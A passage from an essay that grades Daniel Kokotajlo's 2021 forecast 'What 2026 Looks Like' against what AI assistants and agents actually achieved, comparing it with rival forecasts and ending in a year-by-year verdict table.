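Users may not want the additional software either. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of them. A rising share of new apps have almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and their data leave out the software that companies write for themselves.

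### By which standard do assistants work?

The forecast for 2026 was that assistants would "finally work for various serious economic tasks". Judging by what customers paid, this came true for programming in 2025, a year early. By spring 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 to 20 billion, according to *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for a different AI forecast. Those totals include chatbots, so only part of the revenue is evidence about assistants. In a survey that He and colleagues cite, over 70 percent of developers reported using AI daily in 2026.

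If "working" means that the customer gets more done, the systems began working in 2026. The evidence of this gain is good for code changes and modest for finished products. This doesn't count against the forecast, which was explicit that assistants wouldn't yet have accelerated world economic growth.

The evidence for the word "various" in the forecast is weaker. *AI 150 While Claude Codes*, a newsletter from January 2026, describes a surge of interest in Claude Code that extended to work other than programming. This is evidence of interest, not output, and the other fields have nothing as thorough as the two developer studies. Kokotajlo's next sentence went further, predicting that everything people in 2021 dreamed of doing with GPT-3 would be "now actually being done, successfully". That hasn't happened. People still place most of their own shopping orders, and most code changes at Google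 DeepMind still needed a person.

The claim holds on an ordinary reading, in which an assistant works if people pay for it, use it every day and get more done while supervising it, but not if the assistant has to do the whole job alone across the range of errands the essay lists. Kokotajlo told Collier that he feels "pretty good" about this prediction and called 2026 the year of the AI assistant.

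### How others graded the forecast

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly rows add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong, although the printed totals for the last two are eight and six. The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to five out of ten for 2023 and seven out of 16 for 2024.

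The grader spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. The post gives a total for each year but does not score each claim about bureaucracies and apps. The three predictions it singles out as most impressive concern revenue, model size and the computing power used for training, so its high overall marks are little evidence that the forecast was right about bureaucracies. The post lists the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 as one of the two worst misses, while one reader thought it was "completely on the money". They may have been thinking of different kinds of hype, since the verdict depends on whether one looks at chatbots or agents.

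Scott Alexander was more generous in April 2025, when he called the essay a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since 2021 on Astral Codex Ten. He was by then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. A commenter in a thread called *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn* denied that prompt programming libraries had appeared at all and complained that the agents of 2025 still fell short of what the essay had predicted for 2022. But LangChain is such a library, and the essay had predicted only that the first bureaucracies would not be very useful. The commenter also complained that the grading on LessWrong was too kind, which is harder to dismiss because the grader spent less than two minutes on each prediction.

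Kokotajlo thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years, which seems right. He put the stages in a sensible order, but he didn't explain in the essay why apps should start working in 2024 rather than 2023 or 2025.

### Two rival forecasts

The critic of December 2022 expected applications to keep almost working, and AI to be useful only for short, self-contained tasks, each in a separate session. Over the next two years, this prediction was about as accurate as Kokotajlo's. The two agreed about 2023, and the record for 2024 partly supports both, since Klarna's assistant fits Kokotajlo's forecast and Devin's 14 failures fit the critic's.

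In 2025 the record stops matching the critic's expectation of isolated, splashy examples and short, self-contained tasks. One product earns $500 million a year, and a coding agent can work on a large change for hours. The critic's doubts about unsupervised use have held up much better. Companies mostly still have a person check the work where a mistake would be expensive, and some of the best-known accidents happened at companies that didn't.

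Simple extrapolation from 2021 market estimates would have put chatbot revenue in 2025 too low. The day after publishing *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo added an estimate that chatbots were worth around $2 billion a year in 2021, with analysts projecting growth of about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the market would reach 2 × 1.3⁴, or $5.7 billion, in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue alone reached about $20 billion by the end of that year. The categories don't match exactly, because the old estimate covered mainly customer service bots, but Kokotajlo wrote that he expected faster growth and was clearly right.

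Extrapolating ability works much better. METR puts the time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, released 15 months apart, at 2 seconds and 9 seconds. At that growth rate, the horizon would reach 1 hour 23 minutes by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes. The agreement is partly luck, since rounding in the 2-second figure alone could put the projection anywhere from half an hour to four and a half hours. Nobody could have made this projection in 2021, because METR hadn't measured anything yet. Still, it suggests that useful assistants in the middle of the decade were roughly on trend and required no sudden breakthrough.

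Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him in 2021 that the essay seemed about right. One reader replied with their own forecast, in which research models would start using browsers and terminals in 2022. Extrapolation couldn't supply the sequence in between, from a year of bad apps to a year of partial success and then to products that people rely on. Kokotajlo's dates for that sequence were better than either rival's.

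### The verdicts

| Year in the forecast | Predicted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First prompt programming libraries | Ought's library in September, LangChain in October | On time |
| 2022 | First bureaucracies, not very useful | Experiments in 2020 and 2021, few useful products by 2022 | Early |
| 2023 | Investors fund many apps, most of which don't work | Investment up about eightfold, and people rarely returned to the typical app | On time |
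| 2024 | Some failed apps start to work | Growth of Cursor and of customer service assistants | On time |
| 2024 | Hype fades: chatbots | ChatGPT's weekly users tripled | Not observed |
| 2024 | Hype fades: agents | Interest fell from mid-2023 and revived in late 2024 | Early |
| 2024 | Notes-to-self lose the thread | True until o1 in September, and for longer in work with tools | On time |
| 2024 | Bureaucracies impressive but undependable | GPT-4o inconsistent with customers, Devin successful at 3 of 20 tasks | On time |
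| 2024 (from the 2022 argument) | Buying a USB stick works fine | Supervised purchases from early 2025, with errors | Late |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts | Cicero in November 2022 | Early |
| 2025 | Progress from running models longer | o1 in September 2024 | Early |
| 2026 | Assistants earn money from serious work | Coding agents earned hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 | Early |
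| 2026 | Assistants succeed at serious tasks, with supervision | Code changes per developer doubled at one company by April 2026, with less evidence outside programming | On time |
| 2026 | Everything people dreamed of doing with GPT-3 | Websites yes, unsupervised shopping no | Not observed |
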